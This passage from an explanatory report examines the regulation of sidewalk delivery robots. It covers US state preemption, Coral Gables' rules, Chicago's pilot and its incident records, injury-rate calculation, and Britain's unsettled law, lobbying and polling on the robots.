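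Data can help people sooner when it goes to pedestrians. Coco tells BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people and those with low vision, about obstacles its robots encounter in four US cities. The app then shows blocked paths even before there is money for repairs, and users can mark them as clear again.

A draft of San Francisco's 2017 ordinance would have required companies to report on the quality of city sidewalks if the public works department requested it. The Board deleted that item and kept a broader duty to share test data every month. In June 2026, Los Angeles was still only studying the idea. The Los Angeles City Council's *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026) directed engineers to report on how robot data might support the upkeep of city property and whether it could save money.

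### State laws that limit what a city can do

San Francisco, Glendale and West Hollywood could each choose their own rules because California, unlike many other states, has in practice left the matter to its cities. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government takes away a lower level's power to make its own rule.

Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017, limiting them to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) excluding cargo. A 2020 revision raised the limit to 500 pounds and allowed robots onto roads that have no sidewalk. Wessling gives the speed limits as 10 miles per hour on sidewalks and 25 on roads. Pennsylvania followed in November 2020 with limits of 550 pounds (250 kilograms) excluding cargo and 12 miles per hour on sidewalks. Its weight limit is ten times the weight of the Avride robots in Jersey City, and its sidewalk speed limit is the pace of a five-minute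 mile. A robot travelling at that speed has 16 times the kinetic energy of one of equal weight travelling at San Francisco's limit.

These are maximums, and most current delivery robots are far lighter and slower. But companies may later introduce robots up to these limits without asking anyone. Pennsylvania also classes the robot as a pedestrian, which gives it a right to be on the sidewalk and in the crosswalk but leaves open who should give way when a robot and a person meet on a narrow path.

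Florida's law gives robots the same rights as pedestrians on the sidewalk. It also prevents cities from banning them or limiting their number, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*. Policy Options puts the state's speed limit for the robots at 16 kilometres (10 miles) per hour. Cities can still try to regulate how the robots behave. In 2026 Coral Gables, near Miami, became the second city in its county to do so, after Miami Beach.

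Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson told the Coral Gables commission that the robots did not move aside for disabled people and kept to the centre of the sidewalk even when it was wide. A robot as wide as Starship's that drives down the middle of a six-foot sidewalk leaves about 63 centimetres on each side, which is too narrow for most wheelchairs. If it kept to one edge, it would leave about 126 centimetres, which is enough.

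Serve agreed that its robots often use the middle of the sidewalk. Yariel Diaz, its director of accessibility, said this was the safest place, away from car doors and people stepping in from the street. He said a robot stops if it cannot get out of the way quickly. Anderson replied that a stopped robot is itself a barrier if it makes a wheelchair user back up. Diaz also said that robots wait two or three light cycles at a crosswalk so that pedestrians can go first. This helps people who can walk around the robot, but it also keeps the robot longer at the corner, where wheelchair users need the ramp.

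The commission voted unanimously for new restrictions that require robots to yield to pedestrians at all times, limit them to 7 miles per hour and forbid them to wait on a public sidewalk for more than 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. Anderson had wanted a limit of 6 miles per hour, and Serve preferred 8. Commissioners also wanted to restrict advertising, which the company resisted. One commissioner, Ariel Fernandez, said that in his experience the robots stopped to let people cross first, and that he would have preferred to hear more from the company before voting. Serve got six months to comply.

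The duty to yield is the most useful of these rules, if the city can enforce it. The waiting limit does little to keep sidewalks accessible, since a robot could block a ramp for 29 minutes without exceeding the limit. The package does not let Coral Gables reduce the number of robots or keep them off its narrowest blocks, which would probably help most. Anderson also argued that blocking the sidewalk violates the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. A federal claim could matter in Florida because state law cannot override federal law, but her statement in a debate does not settle how the act applies to a private company's robot.

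Philadelphia is considering similar limits. A city council bill, *Amending Title 12 of The Philadelphia Code*, would add a chapter on personal delivery devices to the city's traffic rules. Both the bill and Young's surcharge would have to comply with a state law that already treats the robots as pedestrians, and an operator facing a charge of $1,000 per delivery would have a strong reason to challenge them in court on that ground.

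### Local control or one statewide rule

Supporters of a statewide rule can argue first that the rules in Los Angeles County vary from city to city. Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood each have their own. Glendale is writing some, and the City of Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026) records the approval of a one-year pilot. Long Beach has been preparing recommendations. Kassakhian said that Burbank and Pasadena do not permit the robots. Trips are typically under a mile and a half, but some will still cross a city boundary, and robots may not be able to reach customers on the other side.

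The rules also overlap. Glendale's staff found that Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood all regulate levels of automation, operating areas, parking, insurance, disability access, enforcement and data. If each city has to work through the same list, staff will repeat a good deal of each other's work, and a small city may not have enough staff to do it. Disabled people who travel across the region would also benefit from knowing that robots must give way to them in every city.

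Another fear is that cities will refuse to allow the robots. San Francisco's ordinance and Philadelphia's proposed surcharge support this fear, but the experience of Los Angeles weakens it considerably. Los Angeles requires permits and charges for them, yet Serve grew there from two neighbourhoods in 2023 to 500 robots in 40 neighbourhoods. Serve told LAist that it was open to paying fees in other cities as well. In Santa Monica, Coco runs 50 to 100 robots under the city's own programme, and the official in charge says complaints are rare. Complaints are a weak measure of harm, because many people never learn where to send them, but Santa Monica is at least evidence that a city can regulate robots without driving them out.

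Robot companies can also adapt to differences between cities more easily than most businesses can. They already draw virtual boundaries that robots may not cross, and they can change speed limits in software. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2023) describes California as a place where authorities have tried prohibitive, permissive and collaborative rules. A single state law would prevent further comparison of these approaches just as fleets have become large enough to make it informative.

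The best argument for local control is that the right number of robots depends on the sidewalk's width, its crowds and the condition of its ramps, which change from one block to the next. The Auburn City Code bars robots from certain bike lanes and from sidewalks of certain widths, and setting those limits requires knowledge of the streets. A state legislature can set a minimum clear width, but it won't know when a utility crew has dug up a ramp.

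Cities also lose information when they lose the power to issue permits. Avride began delivering in Arlington, Virginia, in the summer of 2026 and soon added robots, but it declined to disclose how many, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026). San Francisco would know the number in advance and would receive a monthly list of collisions, malfunctions and complaints. This gap makes it hard to judge preemption on safety grounds. A city with a permit system can demand incident reports, as Chicago has done, but a place without one may look safe because nobody records the incidents.

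The arguments for state and city control conflict less than their supporters tend to suggest, because they are strongest on different matters. Rules on brakes, insurance, yielding and the format of incident reports do not need to vary between cities, so a state can set them once. How many robots to allow and which streets they may use depend on local conditions, so Florida seems mistaken to stop cities from limiting numbers, however crowded a sidewalk becomes. A legislature that still wants to decide everything should at least make operators report their fleet sizes, collisions and blocked ramps, and publish the results by street.

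## Chicago's pilot programme and its incident records

Chicago requires robot operators to report injuries, and two city departments review monthly reports from the companies. But residents have spent more than a year petitioning the city to release its safety findings. Most of the public evidence comes from companies defending a product or from residents who wrote in because something had gone wrong. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

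### From a campus trial to the South Side

Starship had been running robots at the University of Illinois Chicago for more than a year when the university asked the city about extending the service into nearby streets, according to Supply Chain Dive. Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced an ordinance in July 2022, and the City Council approved it that September. The ordinance forbids delivery robots on the public way unless the operator has a permit, and confines them to zones set in the permit rules. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) described the permits as non-renewable and lasting two years.

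The city also wanted to learn whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", as Gia Biagi, then its transportation commissioner, put it. *The Robots Are Coming* (Wetli, 2022) reported much the same test when the council voted, but without the vehicle trips. An injury count alone could not answer Biagi's question, because most inconvenience injures nobody and even a safe robot may not have replaced a vehicle trip. Kenneth Meyer, then the business commissioner, expected the city to assess the programme halfway through, using complaints to 311, its non-emergency service line. He did not want robots "all over the city of Chicago all at one time".

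The city licensed Coco in November 2024, and the company started the next month in the West Loop and Fulton Market, just west of downtown. Serve arrived in September 2025 with 50 robots and a much larger territory of 14 neighbourhoods. By February 2026 each company had 50 robots and neither served the South Side, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). A month later, WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reported that Serve was sending out about 75 a day. With Coco's 50, that would put the total nearer 125 than the figure of about 100 still being cited in May. The pilot's end date of May 2027 is also hard to reconcile with a non-renewable two-year permit, unless the city changed the terms, because it falls two and a half years after Coco got its licence.

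Chicago's pilot programme allows a useful comparison between two ways of supervising delivery robots, though the city probably didn't plan it. A person monitors every Coco robot remotely at all times, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves and people step in when necessary. Both fleets operate under the same programme and in the same winters. Separate incident rates for each company, adjusted for where its robots go, could help show whether constant supervision makes sidewalks safer, but the 2025 figures reported in the press combine the two companies.

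### The petition and the 1st Ward

Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park on the North Side, found the robots futuristic until his family had to step out of the way of one. In the summer of 2025 he started a petition, hoping for 250 signatures. The petition's web page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), says it passed 1,000 on Thanksgiving Day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more than 4,300 the following May. The petition asks for a pause until the city has released its findings on safety and disability access, discussed them and the effect on local jobs at a public hearing, and set clear rules. In December 2025 the city added a 311 category for complaints about the robots.

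Bill Conway, the alderperson (city council member) for the 34th Ward, had received only a handful of questions about the robots, although his ward was among the first to get them, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. Daniel La Spata of the 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park, held an online meeting with both companies in February 2026 and surveyed residents about letting the robots into more of the ward. La Spata (2026), in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, announced that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the expansion and that it would not go ahead. Coco could keep its small existing area east of Wood Street.

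Wilkins put the number of responses at roughly 500 in *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. An average Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so only about 1 in 100 answered, and people with strong feelings are more likely to fill in such a form. The ward as a whole may be less hostile than the result suggests. Yariel Diaz of Serve replied that robot delivery was an option for the consumer and "not a mandate", but only the person placing the order has that option.

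The refusal also makes any later evaluation harder. If robots work mainly in wards where politicians accept them, complaints from those wards will probably understate how much residents elsewhere would object.

### Two shattered bus shelters

Less than six weeks after the 1st Ward decision, robots from the two companies smashed through the glass of different bus shelters. On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot in West Town had driven almost halfway past a shelter when it veered into the glass, according to Popular Science. It stopped, backed up several feet and later drove away, shedding glass from its lid. A Coco robot crashed in Old Town on March 24. Neither crash caused reported injuries.

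Crews had replaced the glass in both shelters by mid-morning on Wednesday, and the city held the two companies responsible for the cost, according to *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune article republished by Government Technology. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed improvement. He had a point, since a test is more useful if it exposes faults. But residents can only judge what the city has learned if it publishes what went wrong, and so far the detailed explanations have come from the companies.

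Serve blamed its sensors. Coco first called its crash rare and isolated without giving a cause, and only later pointed to poor light and its remote operator's decision. Carl Hansen of Coco added that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", according to GRASP Lab. That may be true if it means the sensors worked as designed, but they could not reliably detect glass in that light. Less than two weeks before the crash, Coco had announced a new positioning system, trained partly on images from people playing Pokémon Go. The company told Popular Science that geolocation was not the root cause. Its later account is consistent with that, but an outsider would need the robot's log to check either statement.

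Serve now makes its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco bans its robots from driving through them. Neither measure applies elsewhere, though glass doors, shop windows that reach the ground and windbreaks around restaurant terraces could confuse a sensor in the same way. Serve has also been updating its perception software and hardware, which might solve the wider problem. A convincing test would be to drive a robot towards clean glass in different light, with nobody behind the glass, and publish how often it stops.

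### The robot cluster and Serve's expansion

On August 31, 2026, a woman out running filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging a sidewalk. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) placed the scene in Lincoln Park, the neighbourhood where the petition began. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

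An error that affects many robots at once can fill a path that a single lost robot would only partly block. A report limited to injuries would omit such a blockage if it hurt nobody, even though the pilot was supposed to assess this kind of inconvenience.

In October two customers filed proposed class actions accusing the companies of scanning faces and hands without consent, which both companies deny, according to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*. Serve kept expanding despite the lawsuits, and in early December it began serving Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, which have more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The expansion will provide evidence from a part of the city that the pilot had left out. It also means that more restaurants and customers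 would lose a service if the council let the programme end about six months later.

### What each record includes

At least six kinds of record cover these robots. The city holds the operators' reports and the 311 complaints. Robertson's petition has an optional field for describing incidents, and journalists have reported other cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, lists the Serve crash as *Incident 1567* (2026) and the Coco crash as *Incident 1568* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from news reports.

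| Record | What it includes | What it tends to miss | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reports to the city | Injuries, as the permit requires, and monthly reports | Injuries the operator never learns about | Some figures and cases, through the press |
| Residents' log | Collisions, obstruction and general worries | People who have not heard of the petition | Totals and selected quotations |
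| 311 complaints | Complaints to the city under a category added in December 2025 | Earlier events, and people who do not know about the category | Open data on 311 requests, but no announced robot total |
| Press accounts | Dramatic or filmed events, with witnesses | Routine obstruction | Whatever journalists publish |
| AI Incident Database | Events that editors add from published reports | Events the press did not cover | Full entries, sometimes months later |
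| OECD monitor | Events that software finds in the news | Events the press did not cover | AI-written summaries and classifications |

The operators' reports ought to be the most complete, because the companies have video and know about every trip. According to the Tribune article, Coco and Serve together reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles travelled on Chicago sidewalks. Some of these incidents involved harm to the robots. City records mention a Coco robot that someone recovered from a canal in July and three Serve robots that ended up flipped over in December, two of which had been standing still.

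The article also describes a 33-year-old man who needed stitches that autumn after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. A Serve representative said he had "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim on his behalf. An operator report based only on what Serve saw at the time could have shown no injury.

CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* describes a man who turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. He too needed stitches. This is probably the same accident, but the two accounts do not establish that, so anyone adding up press reports could count it twice.

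A Serve representative pointed out in *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025) that a robot carries one three-thousandth of a car's kinetic energy. The comparison is relevant when a robot runs into someone, but much less relevant to a fall, where most of the energy can come from the person's own movement. Jordan also spoke to a restaurant worker who said that a robot had rammed the back of her leg. A bump like that may hurt without causing an injury that anyone reports.

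The petition's log includes many complaints from residents that an injury report would leave out. CBS News found that the most common complaint was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some people also used the log to raise concerns about surveillance, so the total is not a count of incidents. It is also a poor guide to trends. The log grew from about 350 entries on December 8 to about 850 by February 12, or more than 50 a week. The total was more than 900 on February 17, according to the campaign's page, and still only "more than 1,000" in early May, which is fewer than 20 a week even with generous allowance for rounding. The reported size of the fleets had not fallen, and the second period included both bus shelter crashes. It is more likely that entries slowed because the winter's burst of publicity had faded and the keenest complainants had already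 written in than because the robots had become much less troublesome.

People can complain about the robots through Chicago's 311 line without signing a petition. The line handles more than 2.2 million requests a year, and an audit by the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, *OIG Finds Lack of Clarity, Transparency in the 311 Request Process* (2026), warned that its shortcomings risked public distrust. The City of Chicago publishes requests as open data in *311 Service Requests*, so anyone could in principle count the robot complaints, provided the city includes the new category.

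Press accounts supply the most detail, but they disagree about simple facts such as when a crash happened. Popular Science dated the Serve crash to a Monday, while the Tribune put it on Sunday morning. The article on GRASP Lab's website put the Serve crash at about 4 p.m. and Coco's at about 8:30 a.m., but the AI Incident Database lists Coco's at about 4 p.m. The article probably swapped the two times. The robots' own logs would give the exact times.

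The databases have the same problems because they depend on press reports. The AI Incident Database created its entries for both crashes on July 4, more than three months afterwards, and each entry is based on a single news report. The report used for the Serve crash is about an advertisement the company had placed on the repaired shelter to apologise.

The OECD monitor's entry *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* treats the two crashes as one incident. Another of its entries, *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), combines crashes in Chicago with one in Valence. A researcher who added up the entries in both databases would count four for the same two Chicago crashes.

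The monitor's automated classifications can also be wrong. The summary in the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) mentions a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the explanation beneath it describes the machines as humanoid robots and states that no harm occurred. These databases can help researchers find events, but they are a poor basis for measuring how often they happen.

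### Why a count is not a rate

Even a complete list of injuries would not show how risky the robots were. That requires a measure of exposure, such as the distance they travelled:

injuries per 100,000 robot-miles = (injuries ÷ robot-miles) × 100,000

Judging whether the robots are becoming safer requires both injury counts and mileage. Chicago's robots travelled nearly 30,000 miles in 2025; the other figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose they injured three people in 2025 and six in 2026. The count would have doubled, but if the robots travelled 90,000 miles in 2026, the rate would have fallen from about 10 injuries per 100,000 miles to 6.7. If they travelled only 45,000 miles, it would have risen to 13.3.

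Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. Three injuries in 30,000 miles are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 29 per 100,000 miles, using a standard 95% interval for rare, independent events. For six injuries in 90,000 miles, the range is about 2 to 15. The ranges overlap so much that the apparent improvement could easily be luck. Even zero injuries in 30,000 miles would be compatible with a true rate of up to 10 per 100,000 miles, so a first year without injuries would be weak evidence of a low injury rate.

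Underreporting also makes the injury rates less reliable. If the companies learned of only half the injuries, the true rates would be twice the reported ones. If publicity then led more people to report injuries, the measured rate would rise even if the robots behaved no differently.

Coco said that its bus shelter crash was its first collision with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries. But the claim covers several cities and only one type of collision, so it leaves out collisions with people and bicycles, as well as blocked ramps.

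The time robots spend standing on the sidewalk would measure obstruction better than mileage does, because a stalled robot adds no miles while it blocks the path. For collisions, an evaluation should separate busy streets from quiet ones, since a mile at lunchtime in the Loop, Chicago's downtown, brings a robot close to far more people than a mile in an outlying neighbourhood.

### The federal rule for automated cars

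Companies that run driverless cars have stricter reporting duties. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. It relaxed the order in 2025, but companies must still report the most serious crashes within days. The agency publishes the reports in a common format but withholds some details as confidential. The order covers motor vehicles, which federal law defines as vehicles made mainly for public streets, roads and highways. It therefore most likely doesn't cover sidewalk robots, even though they cross roads.

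A similar order for robots would give every city the same definition of an incident and the same deadline for reporting it. A personal injury lawyer suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer that the federal government could help because the robots operate in cities across the country. But a crash order would not provide the total distance the robots travel, which is needed to calculate crash rates. The federal crash reports for cars also lack total mileage, so raw counts cannot fairly rank car companies. Researchers can calculate crash rates for Waymo largely because the company publishes its mileage. A crash order would also leave out most cases of obstruction, the main complaint in Chicago.

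Chicago has a closer model in its own 2019 scooter trial, which used the same type of permit. *City of Chicago Requirements for Scooter Sharing Emerging Business Permit Pilot Program*, publicly available from Urbanism Next, required companies to share data in two standard formats. One of them, the Mobility Data Specification, now covers delivery robots. The city could use it to collect each company's mileage and the time its robots spend stopped, and publish both with the injury reports before the council decides.

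## Britain without a national law, Japan with one

Britain has no legislation specific to delivery robots, so their use has no end date, unlike Chicago's pilot. There is also no permit to revoke, and no robot-specific rule requires operators to report how far their machines travel or whom they hit.

Without permits, there is also no official list of where the robots run. In October 2026 the pedestrian charity Living Streets listed Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol and Cambridge, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The charity's campaign page, *Pavement Overload*, adds Sheffield and Northampton.

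### How the robots arrived

Starship held its first-ever trial in the London borough of Greenwich in 2016, according to Warnes's (2026) investigation for the news site openDemocracy, *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*. It then expanded mostly through deals with shops and delivery apps. The supermarket chain Co-op joined in 2018 and brought the robots to Leeds in 2022. RTIH's *Starship Technologies talks ethical last mile carbon reduction and regulation* described a scheme in Wakefield as a partnership with Co-op and the council. The scheme was open to 13,000 residents at first.

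Robot deliveries expanded faster once the big takeaway apps joined. Uber Eats planned to start them in the Leeds and Sheffield areas in December 2025, according to Reuters' *Uber to launch robot deliveries in UK with Starship Technologies* (2025). In February 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced a partnership with Just Eat, beginning in Sunderland, and by March Just Eat's robots were on Gloucester Road, a busy shopping street in Bristol. These deals did not settle whether the robots may lawfully use the pavement, and no court has settled it since.

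### What the old highway law says

Section 72 of the Highways Act 1835, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to drive a carriage on a footpath beside a road. Parliament had horses and carts in mind. The robots' legal position is probably clearer than campaigners, companies and ministers have suggested in calling it unclear.

In February 2025 Lord Hendy, a transport minister, answered a question from Baroness Boycott, a member of the House of Lords, about which legislation covers the robots. Hendy (2025) wrote that they probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles, and also as motor vehicles if they are intended or adapted for use on a road. He added that a public road includes the pavement. Delivery robots are plainly intended for the pavement, and they also cross the carriageway. The Road Traffic Act 1988 treats every motor vehicle as a carriage for the purposes of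 other Acts, so if the minister's reading is right, the 1835 ban applies to delivery robots.

A 2011 case is a precedent of sorts. The High Court upheld Phillip Coates's conviction, under the same section of the 1835 Act, for riding a Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, on a pavement in Barnsley, a town where delivery robots now run.

But Coates was standing on his machine, whereas a robot has nobody aboard, and the offence requires a person who drives it "wilfully". A prosecutor would have to argue that this person was the company or the remote supervisor, who may not have been steering at the time. Motor vehicle law would cause further trouble because it also requires things like registration and a licensed driver. Hendy said that the courts decide such questions and that nobody had tested the robots' legality there.

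Parliament has had at least one chance to settle the matter. In March 2024, MPs examining a bill on self-driving vehicles considered an amendment on whether the bill could cover pavement robots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2024). The bill became law that year, but in April 2026 Hendy told Parliament that there was still no specific legislation for delivery robots (*Delivery Services*, 2026).

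Both sides want the law clarified. In its letter to the transport secretary, *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), the charity Living Streets asked the government to name the statutory basis for the robots if they are lawful and to say so if they are not. Starship told a trade magazine that the 1835 Act creates uncertainty that could put off investors, but it has operated despite that uncertainty. Nobody has brought the question to court, and bystanders have had to live with the results.

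### Partnership with councils

Simon Lightwood, a junior transport minister, changed how he described the existing services over the spring and summer of 2026. On April 29 he said the government was aware of robots in some towns (Lightwood, 2026). Three weeks later he said it had no involvement in any pavement robot operation in the UK and had approved none (Lightwood, *Delivery Services*, 2026). On July 7 he gave a more reassuring answer, saying that where the robots operate, they do so "in partnership with the relevant local authority" (quoted in Business Matters).

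The May and July answers are compatible, since a council can be a partner in something the government has not approved. The July answer is much harder to reconcile with Bennett's account of Bristol. Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, told the chamber in March that Bristol City Council said it had not been informed of the Just Eat trial and had no policy on delivery robots (Bennett, 2026, *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill*).

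The council was blunter in its reply to a freedom of information request, saying there had been "no approval process to permit delivery robots to be operated in Bristol", according to Tranter in *Our pavements are not for sale*. The council said it had issued no licences, permits or agreements, carried out no risk assessments and placed no conditions on operators. Tranter is a trustee of Living Streets and openly opposes the robots, but the quoted words are the council's. His article appeared in late June, the week the charity launched its campaign, so the reply was public before Lightwood answered.

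Sheffield council seems to have learned of the city's robots by accident. Living Streets wrote that Starship had installed a hub at a scout hut without telling residents, ward councillors or the council's transport and planning officers. The council's electoral manager discovered the hub while checking voter access to the building, which was also a polling station. The council then opened a planning enforcement investigation. Lightwood's sentence may be accurate for Wakefield or Milton Keynes, but it is wrong for Bristol and doubtful for Sheffield.

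Even a real partnership between a council and an operator may guarantee bystanders very little. No national rule sets out what their agreement must contain. One council could insist on a speed limit, insurance and monthly incident figures, while another could only publicly endorse a launch. A council also cannot legalise anything that an Act of Parliament forbids.

Bennett said that, as she understood it, Bristol had no real power to act, which is close to the truth in practice. The Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence to obstruct a highway wilfully and requires highway authorities to protect the public's right to use one. Those provisions suit a skip left across a pavement better than a robot that blocks a dropped kerb (curb ramp) for two minutes and then drives away.

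The lack of records also makes disputes hard to settle. In the autumn of 2026 Living Streets published a video of a Starship robot colliding with a wheelchair user, and the company accused the charity of editing it selectively. If a council had licensed the robot, it could have demanded the operator's footage and logs.

### The government's plan for trials

Ministers have proposed to regulate the robots in three ways, and it is easy to confuse them.

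The permanent solution would be a new legal class for small electric vehicles, the Low-speed Zero Emission Vehicle, which ministers say could include pavement robots. They have promised it only "when parliamentary time allows".

Local control would come from the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill, which the government introduced in July 2025. According to Hendy's answer of April 2026, the bill contains powers to require licences for schemes involving small vehicles, and its term "non-passenger vehicles" covers pavement robots. Bennett proposed an amendment to mention vehicles used for deliveries, but did not intend to push it to a vote. The bill was back in the Commons on April 21, according to Westminster Brief's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill*. Such licences could give English councils powers similar to San Francisco's permit powers, which Florida's cities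 lack.

Trials would come under the Regulating for Growth Bill, one of 37 bills announced when the King opened Parliament on May 13, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Knowledge Notes*. The bill would create "sandboxes", in which ministers can suspend or modify existing laws so that companies can test a product on the real market. The government promises strict safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights in a briefing quoted in Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, has advised Starship on changing the law, according to its case study *Paving the way for autonomous last mile delivery*, though its article on the bill mostly reports the government's words.

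Pedestrians are missing from that list of protected groups. A bystander is neither buying anything nor being paid, and so is not a consumer or a worker. Human rights law might help in an extreme case, but it is an indirect way to protect someone's walk to the shops.

The bill was not yet law in early November. In May the government expected to introduce it over the following months. In July the Department for Transport's *Delivery Services* (2026) still referred to powers the government was "seeking", and gave no start date for a trial. In *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published on September 7, HM Treasury promised powers to help businesses test technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments". On November 6 Warnes still referred to an "expected law change". Until the bill passes and ministers use its powers, a new robot service in England has no stronger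 legal basis than the first one had.

The government has made two promises about the trials that matter to bystanders. Lightwood said local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial and would shape how it ran. The Department for Transport said no permanent regulations would come into force without detailed public consultation. The second promise needs scrutiny because, according to the May briefing, the bill would let successful changes "quickly be embedded permanently into law". It would be a poor time to ask people whether they want the robots at all after a trial, when a fleet is already on the streets and the rules could quickly become permanent.

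The department says a key part of the trial will be understanding how robots affect pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable. That will be hard in Milton Keynes, where robots have been running since 2018, because people they put off walking may have changed their habits years ago, and a survey on the pavement would miss them. A more useful trial would count who uses the pavements in some towns before robots first arrive, then compare those towns with similar ones that stay without robots. It would also need data on mileage and stopping times, which Chicago has not published.

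### Deliveroo, and the call for a ban

Operators have not waited for the bill. In early October 2026, the delivery company Deliveroo was about to start using Coco robots in Canary Wharf, with Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham to follow. Business Matters reported that the councils in all five areas allow robot deliveries. Canary Wharf is a privately owned business estate, so the landowner's agreement matters there at least as much as the council's. Miki Kuusi, Deliveroo's chief executive, said that people easily imagine problems, but the robots blend in once they are on the street.

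That week Living Streets called for an outright ban and asked the government to halt all robot deliveries until Parliament had debated and decided the matter. British evidence is too thin to show that the robots do more harm than good, which would be the case for a permanent ban, but the case for a halt is only that Parliament should decide before companies do, and the minister's letter gives some support to that. The charity worries that consulting the public while robots are already operating would legitimise what the operators have done, and that companies know a technology is harder to remove than to keep out.

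The best argument against a halt is that it would use a law about carriages to stop services some people rely on. Rory Daniels of techUK, a trade association, argued in *The Debate* (Moloney, 2026) that the robots bring shopping and medicine to housebound people and help small restaurants reach customers. He too wants national rules that put safety and accessibility first, and he complained that the present law leaves operators without certainty and the public without guaranteed protection. Living Streets agrees with him on that last point.

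### Starship's lobbying

Warnes used government emails released under freedom of information law to show that Starship had worked hard to change the law. Lisa Johnson, its vice-president for global public affairs, led the effort over several years and repeatedly met senior officials. She is married to the top adviser of Angela Rayner, a senior Labour politician, and has close ties to others in the party.

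Much of the campaign was public. Johnson brought a robot to a committee hearing, according to House of Commons records, and in 2025 the robots were taken to Downing Street for a meeting with Keir Starmer, then prime minister, according to RTIH's *Starship Technologies delivery robots make their way to 10 Downing Street*. In a briefing for MPs, Starship Technologies asked them to table parliamentary questions and write to ministers in support of legislation. The company has offered to build a new fleet in Britain and create 555 jobs by 2035 if the government clarifies the rules.

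The emails and meetings show that Starship had access to the government, which later promised what the company had asked for. They do not show that the lobbying caused the bill, which also covers medicines, ships and defence technology and would probably exist without any robots. Starship's efforts more plausibly explain why a Treasury announcement about growth includes delivery robots among its examples.

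Starship asked for local authorities to have the power to license robots, as they would e-scooters. This would help councils as well as the company, because Starship would get the legal certainty it wants and a council such as Bristol could refuse a licence. But access to ministers was unequal. They heard from Starship repeatedly before the bill was announced, while a pedestrian in Sheffield had no way of knowing there was an issue to raise with them.

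### What the polls can tell

Living Streets has published two different figures for public opposition. In October it cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements. Its appeal to supporters, *My pavements are not for sale*, puts the figure at half of Britons. In both places, it also says that four in five people think the robots could cause problems for blind or disabled pedestrians.

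The matching second figure suggests a single poll, but the charity has not explained the difference. The higher figure could exclude people who answered "don't know". If 50% opposed the robots and about 17% had no opinion, opponents would make up 60% of those with an opinion. The difference could also come from two separate polls or differently worded questions. Business Matters noted that the charity gave neither the sample size nor the dates, and the appeal does not include the question's wording. Until the full tables are public, the figures support only the claim that half or more opposed the robots.

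YouGov's older survey, *Signed, sealed, delivered*, questioned more than 1,700 British online shoppers between February 14 and March 6, 2025, and found that 37% felt negative about robots delivering packages. Those respondents were thinking as customers, and someone who is glad to receive a parcel from a robot might still not want to meet one on the way to work.

Supporters prefer a survey by Cambridgeshire County Council. Daniels wrote that 93% of residents surveyed liked or loved their local robots. This need not contradict the national poll, because people in Cambridgeshire were judging machines they could see, while most people in a national sample have probably never encountered one. People can also like a robot without thinking it belongs on the pavement. The planned trial could survey the same random sample of residents, using the same question, before the robots arrive and a year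 later.

### Japan's notification law

Unlike Britain, Japan covers these robots in its national traffic law. The provisions for robots in its amended Road Traffic Act took effect on April 1, 2023. They created a class called the remotely operated small vehicle, which a person controls by sending commands from elsewhere, with or without automatic systems that prevent collisions. Such a vehicle follows much the same rules as a pedestrian, so it may use the sidewalk and must obey pedestrian signals.

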